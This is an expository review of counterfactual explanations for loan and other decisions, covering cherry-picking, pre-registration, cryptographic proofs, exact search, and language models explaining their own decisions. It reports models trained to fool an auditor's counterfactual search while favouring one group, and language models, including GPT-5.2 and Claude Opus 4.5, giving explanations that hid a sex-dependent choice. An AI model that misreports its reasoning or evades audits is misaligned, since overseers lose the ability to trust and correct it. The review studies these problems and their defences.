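Pooled explanations can sometimes reveal a false claim about the model. Hinns and colleagues give the example of an "exclusive or" rule, which approves an application if exactly one of two conditions holds. The conditions are that gender, recorded as 0 or 1, is 1 and that income is above 50,000.

Suppose the lender claims to use a linear model, like the loan model in the first section. It tells an applicant with gender 0 and an income of 40,000 that a higher income would have led to approval. It tells another, with gender 1 and an income of 60,000, that a lower income would have. In a linear model, extra income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so these two applicants can prove that the lender's account is false by comparing their explanations.

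Hinns and colleagues generalize this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of points to which the family's models can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. The dimension is three for straight-line boundaries in two dimensions, and the exclusive-or pattern needs four points. The dimension isn't enough by itself, because a family containing only the exclusive-or rule has a dimension of zero. The auditor also has to know which family the lender claims to use and which patterns of answers its models can produce.

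Retail banks have long used linear scorecards, so this check could be useful, although Hinns and colleagues note that no law requires such simple models. The check would not catch a lender that really uses a linear model with a penalty for women and gives every woman a counterfactual about her income.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because cherry-picking is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the lender's choices beforehand. They want lenders to disclose all settings, seeds and computing limits. If a method depends on chance, the seeds should come from a general policy, such as a list declared in advance.

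This would work well against a lender that picks a seed for each applicant. Suppose again that 60 percent of runs mention gender, and that 20 applicants are in this position. If the lender can choose a seed for each of them, it will usually need only a few tries per person to keep gender out of all 20 letters. If it has to use one seed for everybody, and the runs are independent, the chance that a given seed keeps gender out of all 20 is about one in 90 million.

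Auditing works less well against a lender that designs the whole procedure around the answers it wants. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) searched among accurate models for ones that gave a desired explanation, a practice they describe as "lying through omission". They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. On 23 data sets, they tried to make the most important feature look unimportant, using SHAP scores instead of counterfactuals. In about a third of the data sets, an hour of ordinary automated search found no model that was more accurate than the original and moved that feature out of the top three. In a similar share, almost every more accurate model moved it out of the top three. Where the data allowed such a model, a search designed to find one took six minutes on average.

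A bank could run such a search on years of old applications before it registers anything. Pre-registration also depends on people following the plan they registered. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), one participant observed that it offers no strict guarantees unless the researcher chooses to honor it. Another seemed willing to return to test data that the protocol had put off limits, apparently without seeing the problem. A lender with something to hide would have a stronger motive to deviate from its plan.

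### Searching without chance

Lenders could avoid the problem of seeds by using a method that always finds the nearest counterfactual. This has been difficult for complex models, but it is becoming practical for random forests and similar models. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) rewrites such a model as one large tree that divides all possible applications into boxes, such as incomes between 30,000 and 35,000 combined with debts under 5,000. Every application in a box gets the same decision, so the nearest counterfactual is the closest point in any box with the other decision. Once the software has built an index of the boxes, it can find that point quickly enough for interactive use.

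*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several other exact approaches on ten data sets and gives guidance on when to use each. These approaches can also account for which changes are plausible or possible for a person.

An auditor who has the model and the distance measure can use a method like this to recompute the answer and confirm that no nearer counterfactual exists. Hinns and colleagues used a random forest in their main experiments, which these methods can handle. Bob could no longer blame an unlucky random seed. But he could still choose the distance measure, and two counterfactuals can be equally near, so the lender would have to commit to both a distance measure and a rule for breaking ties.

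### Proving which procedure ran

Many lenders won't give their model to an auditor, let alone to an applicant. Cryptography can let a lender prove how it made an explanation while keeping the model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two established tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is like a sealed envelope that the lender hands over in advance. Nobody else can read the contents, and the lender can't change them later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information.

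The procedure works as follows:

1. The lender commits to the model's internal weights and to a secret random number. It either commits to the settings of the explanation method or makes them public.
2. An applicant sends their data and a random number of their own.
3. The sum of the two numbers determines all the random choices in the explanation method, so neither side controls them.
4. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model through the stated method.
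5. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

The shared random number prevents Bob's private reruns, because he gets only one draw and can't predict it. A lender that disliked the result could still report a technical fault and ask the applicant to try again with a new number, so an auditor should also track failed requests.

Yadav and colleagues built the system for LIME, a method that samples points around the applicant's data and fits a simple linear model to the decisions at those points. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests the team also tested had five or six trees, so a proof for a large commercial model could take much longer.

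They did not test counterfactual explanations, but one version of their method finds a counterfactual before running LIME. It moves away from the applicant's data in several random directions until the decision changes, keeps the closest point where that happens, and runs LIME there. The proof covers this search. Each proof took almost five minutes, which would be acceptable for a loan decision that takes days. A similar proof for counterfactual explanations therefore looks feasible, although a search in a few random directions may miss the nearest counterfactual.

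A valid proof doesn't show whether the method was a good choice, and its settings may stay secret from the applicant. It also can't show whether the lender built the model to produce harmless explanations. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular program for training tree-based models. It proves that the model came from running the stated training procedure on a data set the lender has committed to, without revealing the data or the model. But a lender could train 100 models, choose the one with the most convenient explanations and produce a valid proof for it.

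Secure hardware is another option. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read. The processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the program's initial code and settings, along with a new number from the checker so that nobody can reuse an old report. The checker has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of relying on a mathematical proof.

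*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such hardware to run agreed tests on a confidential model and publish the overall result in a public log. An auditor could use the same approach to rerun a lender's counterfactual search for thousands of applicants and publish how many received the top-ranked explanation. This would show only what happened inside the protected area, so the lender could still have tried other procedures on its own computers before agreeing to the test.

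### One standard for a whole sector

All these tools let the lender choose which procedure to commit to. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators develop shared standards for each sector, covering models, methods, ranking rules, constraints and reporting. Like a single prescribed distance, a shared ranking rule would stop Bob from switching rules after seeing the candidates. Bank supervisors are already considering the broader issue of explainability. BIS's *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on how regulators can address it, says that the limited explainability of complex AI models poses significant challenges for financial institutions and regulators.

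A standard would be more effective against selective reporting than disclosure alone, because it removes choices that an auditor cannot observe. A bank could still give other advice. It could report the standard explanation for every refusal and add suggestions that suit the applicant better, which would avoid some of the harm of applying the same distance measure to everybody.

But a badly chosen standard would hide the same facts at every bank. Regulators might well decide that explanations should mention only things people can change. No lender would then tell the woman in the example about e1, and each could prove that it had followed the rules. Such a standard would need a separate test for discrimination, such as running refused applications as both a man's and a woman's at several income levels. At 28,000 euros, the model in the example would approve this applicant as a man, and the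 test would show whether it would also approve her as a woman.

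## Models trained so that their counterfactuals mislead an auditor

An auditor who doesn't trust a lender's letters can run a search method on the lender's model to produce her own counterfactuals. This protects her from a lender that only picks among true explanations, but not from one that trained its model to mislead her search. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a model can pass a fairness test based on counterfactuals and still let its owner favor one group. Some of the same researchers had shown a year earlier that a biased model could look unbiased in LIME and SHAP explanations. Hinns and colleagues use the term "fairwashing" for manipulating explanations to make a model look fairer than it is.

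### A test based on the cost of recourse

The cost of recourse is the distance between a refused person's data and their counterfactual. To test a model, the auditor compares the average distance for refused people in two groups. Slack and colleagues call a model "recourse fair" if the averages differ by no more than a chosen threshold. If the average is 6 for refused women and 5 for refused men, the model passes with a threshold of 2 but fails with a threshold of 0.5.

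The test can reveal differences that don't show up in approval rates. A lender could approve equal shares of men and women but leave the refused women much further from approval. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, studied five data sets on credit and income. They count a gap only when the disadvantaged group is further from approval. One common correction, which gives some training records more weight, brought the groups' approval rates closer together in 13 of 15 comparisons. But it also raised the average gap in distance from approval from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both gaps are small, but the increase shows that making approvals fairer need not make recourse fairer.

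The test can itself miss a disparity between groups because it leaves out everyone the model approved. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, and each refused person needs changes that cost 10. The model passes, although women need recourse three times as often. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) proposes averaging the cost over the whole group instead. If approved people count as zero, the average is 2 for men and 6 for women.

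### How a search can miss the nearest counterfactual

The test is only as accurate as the auditor's estimate of each person's distance to approval. Many methods estimate this distance with a search like Wachter's, which starts from the person's data and takes small steps that each improve the result. The search stops when no small step helps, so it can end at a local solution and miss a nearer counterfactual.

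Suppose a model uses a single feature and approves anyone with a value below 26 or above 50. Its score is lowest at 28 and rises in both directions from there. For an applicant at 30, the nearest approved value is just under 26. But a search that moves in whichever direction improves the score will go up from 30 and won't stop until it passes 50.

| Where the search starts | Where it ends | Distance from the applicant, at 30 |
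|---|---|---|
| 30 | just above 50 | 20 |
| 27 | just below 26 | 4 |

Both counterfactuals are valid, and both rows use the same model, applicant and search method. An auditor who starts the search from the recorded value of 30 will conclude that this applicant needs a change of 20. A lender that knows the other starting point can tell the applicants it favors about the change of 4.

### What the auditor would have seen

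Slack and colleagues trained neural networks to pass the recourse test while still letting one group gain approval with much smaller changes. They did this for four search methods: Wachter's, a variant that favors changing fewer features, DiCE, and a method that favors counterfactuals similar to typical approved cases.

The experiments used two data sets. In the German credit data, the protected group was women. The Communities and Crime data set describes American communities by 99 demographic and economic features, and the model predicts whether a community has violent crime. Here the protected group was communities where more than half of the residents are Black. A prediction of low risk is the favorable outcome, since a community rated high-risk could lose funding.

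These are the average costs that Wachter's method found on the Communities and Crime data:

| | Ordinary model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-Black communities | 22.70 | 35.68 |
| Other communities | 19.11 | 35.31 |
| Gap the auditor sees | 3.59 | 0.37 |
| Other communities, by the hidden route | 21.39 | 1.76 |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 80.9% |

With a threshold of 1, the auditor would have failed the ordinary model and passed the manipulated one. On the hidden route, the favored communities needed about a twentieth of the change that her search found. Neither the manipulated model's accuracy nor a check for realism would have made her suspicious. The counterfactuals on the hidden route looked more realistic than those she would have found, by a measure based on distance to real cases.

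In the table, recourse appears to require far larger changes from both groups under the manipulated model than under the ordinary one. An auditor who trained her own model on the same records might have noticed this and asked why. But the difference wouldn't have proved manipulation, because equally accurate models can have different counterfactuals even when nobody has manipulated them.

The manipulation worked less well with the other three methods. The changes an auditor would have found were between 2.3 and 4.5 times as large as the hidden ones. With DiCE, the gap between the groups was about 7, compared with 24 for the ordinary model, but a strict auditor would still have noticed it. The manipulation also worked less well on the credit data, probably because the search there could change only seven features, according to Slack and colleagues.

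The paper doesn't report how large a change the hidden route would have required of majority-Black communities. Its figures therefore show that the auditor's search overstated the change required of the favored group about twentyfold, but not how much the requirements for the two groups really differed. If the route was open to everyone, the unfairness would be that the owner told only one group about it.

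The auditor could therefore check for this without a better search, by asking for the explanations the owner issued and comparing them with her own. If the owner had recommended changes of size about 2 where her search found only changes of size 35, she would know something was wrong. The check works only if the owner hands over all the explanations it issued.

### Defenses and their price

The most effective defense Slack and colleagues tried was to add random noise to each person's data before starting the search. With Wachter's method on the Communities and Crime data, this cut the hidden route's advantage from 20.1 times to 1.2 times. The auditor's search also found counterfactuals much closer to the original data for both groups, at average distances of 11.7 and 10.3.

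Accuracy in this test was 75.3 percent, and Slack and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as a drawback of the defense. But the starting point of a search can't change a finished model's predictions, so the figure seems to belong to a new network that they trained to fool the noisy search. If so, the defense makes a cheating company's model less accurate without affecting an honest company's. For two of the other methods, noise removed almost all of the advantage, and the manipulated models were still about 80 percent accurate.

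Other starting points gave less protection. When the search began at the average of the approved cases, the hidden route still required a change 16.9 times smaller, and when it began at a random point, 4.3 times smaller. These were single searches, whereas Wachter and colleagues had recommended running several and keeping the best result. In the one-feature example, suppose each search starts at a random value between 25 and 35. Each has a 30 percent chance of starting below 28 and finding the shorter route, so ten searches will find it at least once 97 percent of the time. With 99 features, a random start may be much less likely to land in the right region.

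Letting the search change fewer features also helped prevent this manipulation. As Slack and colleagues reduced the number from 99 to 59, removing ten at random each time, they could no longer train a model with a hidden route that required only small changes. Accuracy hardly changed. However, restricting the search can hide discrimination, as it would have for the law students.

A smaller model gives its owner less room to shape the decision boundary. When the model had a quarter of the parameters, the hidden advantage shrank substantially, but accuracy fell from 80 to 72 percent. An honest company would lose that accuracy too, so I would not make smaller models a general rule. Slack and colleagues give the milder advice to use the most compact model that is accurate enough for the job.

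### How far the result reaches

The experiments covered only neural networks, which are flexible enough to hide such a route. Slack and colleagues note that important decisions often rely on other kinds of model, and they leave open whether those are vulnerable. A simple scorecard like the loan model in the first section is safe from this particular trick because its score has no dip, so a search can't start on the wrong side of one.

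The owner also has to know which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They did not test whether a model trained to fool one method would also fool another. An auditor can therefore run several methods and keep the valid counterfactual that requires the smallest change for each person. The true minimum can't be larger than the change in any valid counterfactual she has found, so an extra method can improve her estimate but can't make it worse.

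Later research concentrated on a different problem, keeping counterfactuals valid when the model changes. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) list 18 methods for this, but only five for keeping counterfactuals stable when the input changes slightly. They place the work of Slack and colleagues in the second category.

The choice of search method can distort the recourse test even when nobody is cheating. Cavus and Yardimci compared WIT, NICE and a third method, MOC, which evolves a population of candidates toward several goals at once. The gap between groups in the difficulty of recourse differed significantly among the methods. WIT did worst, and MOC's gap was close to zero. The type of model made no statistically significant difference, but the result for distance was borderline (p = 0.058), so I would not conclude that model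 type doesn't matter.

Cavus and Yardimci conclude that MOC is the fairest method. That may be right for someone issuing advice, but a small gap between groups is not in itself a reason for an auditor to prefer a method. Once she has chosen how to measure distance and which features may change, each model has one true gap, and a method that finds none may have missed it. She needs the method whose distances come closest to the true minimum distances.

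### Searches that prove they found the nearest

Exact methods translate the model, the distance and any constraints into a problem for a mathematical solver. The solver rules out whole regions of possible inputs until there can be no nearer counterfactual. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach always finds the best valid counterfactual if one exists, whereas a step-by-step search may return a worse one or none.

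In the one-feature example, an exact method would return 26. If an exact method could have handled the manipulated network, it would have reported an average cost of at most 1.76 for the favored communities, because the hidden route led to approval at that average cost.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* warns that approximate methods can recommend changes more than ten times as large as necessary, and that these errors can affect some people more than others. Uneven errors could create or hide a gap between groups. For models of 100 trees, the paper's own method almost always found a counterfactual and proved that none was nearer. For random forests whose trees contribute graded scores, its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set. An auditor who stops the search early gets the best counterfactual found so far and a limit on how much nearer any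 other could be.

The nearest counterfactual can be unrealistic. On the Adult census data, 96 percent of the nearest counterfactuals passed a plausibility test, but on a small data set about seeds only 18 percent did. When the solver also had to satisfy the plausibility test, the median time rose to between 9 and 43 seconds.

These methods work on only some kinds of model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that they have been particularly successful for groups of decision trees. Neural networks are harder. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) notes that an earlier solver might never finish on a network with about 20 units. The paper's method was about as fast as step-by-step search at the network sizes tested.

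These exact methods require units that a solver can describe with straight lines, such as the common ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The networks that Slack and colleagues manipulated used tanh, a smooth curve, so the methods could not have handled them as they were. An auditor could ask for a ReLU network instead, but would still have to find out whether a solver could handle a network of that size.

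### A guarantee for more than one case

An ordinary counterfactual describes one changed application. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) instead divide the features into those that change, those that must stay as they are, and those that may take any value, and prove that the decision changes for every application that fits the description.

In the loan model, which requires a score of 15, an income of 42 was enough only if the debt didn't grow and the years in the job didn't fall. An income of 50 with a debt of 10 is enough however long the applicant has been in the job, since even with no years the score is 25 − 10 + 0 = 15. The second explanation requires a bigger raise, but it remains true if the applicant changes jobs to get that raise. The applicant also learns from it that the debt must not grow.

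To find such an explanation, the method first looks for a set of changes in which every feature is necessary, meaning that if the person kept the old value of any one feature, no change to the others in the set would be enough to change the decision. It then uses the solver to check, one at a time, whether each remaining feature can vary freely without undoing the new decision.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on a laptop, using 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. The models were XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and small ReLU networks with 273 to 1,121 parameters. Searches took an average of 2.1 seconds for the tree models and 0.31 seconds for the networks, and all finished within the five-minute limit. The explanations changed about two features on average.

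The guarantee was broader for the tree models, where on average 58 percent of the features could take any value, compared with 17 percent in the networks. For 22 percent of the network predictions, no feature could vary, so the guarantee covered just one case. Moving the counterfactual further from the decision boundary reduced this share to 12 percent. The network explanations were also long for a letter to an applicant, because besides the two changes they listed about 20 features that had to stay the same.

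The method's main drawback for the recourse test is that it ignores distance. In the one-feature example, the values 50.1 and 25.9 both change the only feature, so the method could return either. An auditor who averaged the sizes of the changes these explanations require might therefore repeat the original mistake, even with a proof that each counterfactual was valid.

Leaving out unnecessary features can also hide discrimination. Suppose the loan model subtracted 5 points from every woman's score, and a woman was refused for being 6 points short. Changing only her recorded sex would leave her one point short. Changing her recorded sex and raising her income slightly would be enough, but the method would reject this explanation because a larger raise alone would also work. It would reject combinations of sex with debt or years in the job for the same reason. Sex would therefore never appear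 among the changes, although it accounts for five of the six missing points.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every counterfactual that changes the fewest possible features. They did this only for the tree models, whose thresholds divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. The search had not finished after five minutes for 428 of the 3,755 decisions. Half of the remaining decisions had 19 or more equally close counterfactuals, and one had 17,697. Even a provider that must report a closest counterfactual by this measure can therefore have thousands to choose from.

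None of this yet gives an auditor a proven answer for a network like the one Slack and colleagues used. That network had 99 inputs, four layers of 200 units and roughly 140,000 parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 tests. For a model of that size, the auditor can run several search methods from many starting points and compare the results with the letters the company sent. If a regulator wants proof that no smaller change would reverse a decision, it may have to require a model that a solver can handle, such as a moderately sized group of decision trees.

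## Language models that explain their own decisions by counterfactuals

A large language model can make a decision and also explain it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a clinician who asks a model about a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. The model predicts a high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have led it to predict a low risk, and the model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough.

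A counterfactual that a language model gives to explain its own decision is called a self-generated counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues trace the idea to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). The search methods in the earlier sections run candidates through the model until one changes the decision. A language model usually writes its answer without testing any candidates, so its counterfactual is a prediction about its own behavior, which can be false even if nobody intends to mislead.

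### Checking the answer in a fresh conversation

Anyone who can use the model can check such a counterfactual by entering the changed case in a new conversation and seeing whether the model gives the predicted answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this test on seven open models and six data sets.

One example is a school math problem about a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and adding gummy worms doubles the total to 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B solved this correctly. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem in a new conversation.

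The check needs a new conversation because earlier messages influence the model. On the math problems, none of the counterfactuals from Mistral Small 24B produced the target answer in a new conversation, but 86 percent did when the model could still see its original answer and the request for a counterfactual. Earlier messages can also lower the success rate. On a set of imaginary decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, 90 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals worked in a new conversation, compared with 77 percent when the model could see the old one.

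An applicant who follows the advice will come back as a new case, so a new conversation is the right test of it. A user who checks the advice by asking again in the same chat may get false reassurance.

### Three data sets with every case already decided

Running the changed case shows whether a counterfactual is valid, but not whether a smaller change would also have worked. Mayne and colleagues got around this by building three data sets so small that they could run each model on every possible case:

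- **Income:** the model sees a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than \$50,000. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 cases.
- **House prices:** the model sees floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and predicts whether the house costs more than \$1.5 million. There are 1,600 cases.
- **Heart disease:** the model sees age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and predicts whether the patient has the disease. There are 1,936 cases.

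Once the researchers had a model's decision on every case, they could look up whether a counterfactual was valid and find the nearest valid one. The model's accuracy about American incomes didn't matter, because the test compared its counterfactuals only with its own decisions.

They measured closeness by Gower distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. The distance goes from 0 for identical cases to 1 for cases at opposite extremes on every feature. In the income data, age runs from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, and education runs from rank 1 to rank 24, a range of 23.

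Suppose a model predicts an income below \$50,000 for a 30-year-old with a high school diploma (rank 16), and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction is to an associate's degree (rank 20).

| Changed case | Age part | Education part | Gower distance | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, some college but no degree (rank 19) | 0 | 3/23 = 0.130 | 0.065 | below \$50,000 |
| 30, associate's degree (rank 20) | 0 | 4/23 = 0.174 | 0.087 | above \$50,000 |
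| 50, master's degree (rank 22) | 20/79 = 0.253 | 6/23 = 0.261 | 0.257 | above \$50,000 |

If the model offers the 50-year-old with a master's degree, its counterfactual is valid but further away than necessary. The excess distance is 0.257 − 0.087 = 0.170, or 17 percent of the span of the data. If it offers the 30-year-old with some college, the counterfactual is invalid and doesn't count toward the average excess distance.

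Under this distance, one level of education counts as much as about 3.4 years of age, and going from kindergarten to first grade counts as much as going from a bachelor's to a master's degree.

### Far away or wrong

Mayne and colleagues made two requests of seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one, they simply asked the model to revise the case so that its answer would change. In the other, they asked for the smallest revision that would do this and explained Gower distance. These are the averages over the seven models:

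| Data | Request | Valid | Excess distance when valid | Exactly the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

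Across all models and data sets, the counterfactual was exactly the nearest one in 2.9 percent of cases under the first request and 14.9 percent under the second. No model exceeded 32 percent on any data set.

When o3 was free to make any change, it gave a valid counterfactual every time, but overshot the nearest one by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than \$1.5 million, in 46 percent of cases it chose the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That answer is true, but a homeowner learns almost nothing from it about what the model relies on, because anyone could have guessed that the biggest possible house would be expensive.

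When asked for the smallest change, o3 gave valid counterfactuals in only 50, 40 and 32 percent of cases on the same three data sets. The valid ones were very close to the smallest change that would have worked, and more than half matched it exactly. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to the models making very small edits, which worked only when the case was already close to the decision boundary. A model that always took one small step in the right direction could get similar results even if it could not predict where its boundary was.

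Someone who follows an invalid counterfactual may spend years on a change and be refused again, though running the model once on the changed input would have exposed the mistake. That check doesn't catch a distant counterfactual, which does change the decision but asks for a much larger change than necessary. A regulator that judged companies only by how often their explanations were valid would therefore favor those that always recommended extreme changes.

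### What held the models back

The pattern persisted when Mayne and colleagues reworded the two requests in 20 ways, switched to three other distances, and made the models' output more random. They then tested possible causes.

One possible explanation for the invalid counterfactuals was that the models might have no stable decision boundary. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them. The predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of the invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every version, so unstable decisions explain few of the failures.

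The models might also have been unable to calculate the distance. In a multiple-choice test, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house, so guessing would score 25 percent. Models that don't reason at length before answering scored between 58 and 72 percent, so weak arithmetic may have contributed to their failure at the main task. The reasoning models also failed at the main task, even though they scored at least 98 percent on this test and o3 got all 1,000 questions right.

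The remaining possible cause was the models' limited ability to predict their own decisions. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering about houses. The reasoning compared distances well but never addressed what the model itself would answer about the changed house. It relied on general ideas, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often described the decision as if another model would make it.

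The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan with instructions to propose a change, predict its own answer in a new conversation, adjust the change, and repeat this for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but the share of valid counterfactuals rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed that the model often predicted its own answers wrongly, though they did not measure how often.

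In this experiment, the models could not run themselves on a candidate counterfactual, but software could do that for them. For the house data, a company could run the model once on all 1,600 houses, then look up the nearest counterfactual for each customer. With more features, it could use a search method from the earlier sections. I would trust a counterfactual from such a search more than one the model produced by predicting its own decisions, however capable the model.

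The seven models are now far behind the best ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on a model released in 2026. Newer models may well do better, but general ability had no clear relationship with success among these seven. Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model, found the exact nearest counterfactual for incomes slightly more often than GPT-4.1 or o3.

### Larger models and ordinary text

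*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) found that larger models more often succeed in producing counterfactuals that change their own answers. The study tested ten open models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited version. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that succeeded.

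Much of the gain from model size came among the smaller models. With the plainest prompt, the edit worked on 3 percent of film reviews for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 44 percent at 3 billion, 80 percent at 8 billion and 82 percent at 70 billion. This may explain why Mayne and colleagues, whose smallest model had 27 billion parameters, saw no such trend. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their main results the larger Llama model beat the smaller one on all six data sets, and results for the other two families were mixed.

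To measure how human the explanations looked, Kalyvas and colleagues also calculated what share of a model's edits fell on words that people had marked as supporting the text's label. With one of their prompts, the model had to list the words behind its decision first and then change only those. This prompt matched the human markings best in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and it also kept the text closest to the original in 15.

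For the larger Qwen models, these better-looking explanations were less often true. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of edits on human-marked words rose from 43 percent under the plain prompt to 60 percent, while the share of edits that changed the model's answer fell from 92 to 82 percent. The second share also fell for the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models, by 7 and 11 percentage points. On the sentence task, it fell by only 0.6 to 4.4 points across the three models. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt used to produce these explanations lowers faithfulness in general, but compared with the plain prompt, the share of edits that changed the answer rose in 11 of the 20 combinations and fell in nine. Their conclusion fits better when the comparison is with a prompt that kept the original classification in the conversation, which did better in 13 of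 the 20.

A close match with human reasons is weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model. Suppose a model rates reviews partly by the director's name. No annotator would mark that name as evidence, so an explanation that changes only "dull" to "gripping" would look sensible but omit the model's use of the name, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

### Predicting the model from its explanations

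Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets people infer the model's answers to changed questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with 28 volunteers and explanations written by GPT-4, a 2023 model. The explanations gave ordinary reasons, and the changed questions were the counterfactuals. For instance, a participant might see the model's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then guess its answer about a sports car.

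Participants guessed correctly 61.4 percent of the time without the explanation and 63.4 percent with it. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 700 questions in each condition, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth present the result as evidence that explanations help. Some participants switched from a right guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One reasoned that the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

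A larger study from February 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues), had more encouraging results. Its first author also led the boundary experiments. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other language models tried to predict each model's decisions on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on topics including health, business and ethics. The models' explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of the prediction errors. For example, an explanation that raises a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent removes 30 percent of its errors.

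This doesn't contradict the 2025 results, because a model may correctly report that age affected its decision without being able to give the age at which the decision would change. The model also needed little self-knowledge to produce useful explanations. When the researchers replaced its explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer, the predictors did almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the model's own explanations removed 36 percent of the predictors' errors, and the substitutes removed 32 percent.

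About 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A truthful counterfactual for the first choice would have been "If the men and women had changed places, I would have swerved." The model's explanation gave no sign that its choice depended on sex. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

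Neither study gave the predictors a counterfactual generated by the model itself as the explanation, so the results don't show whether such counterfactuals help people predict the model's decisions. A nearest counterfactual probably would help, because it locates the decision boundary, but a distant one like the mansion example probably would not.

Longer output may be harder to predict than a choice between two answers. In 2025, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* found that a model's explanations helped people predict how it would summarize news, but left much room for improvement in predicting its medical suggestions.

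### Training models to predict themselves

The 2025 boundary study suggested that the failures occur because ordinary training rewards a model for knowledge of the outside world, but never for correctly predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Several teams have since tried to add such a reward. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to state how their answer would change if a cue were removed from the question. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation by how well an outsider can use it to predict the model's behavior.

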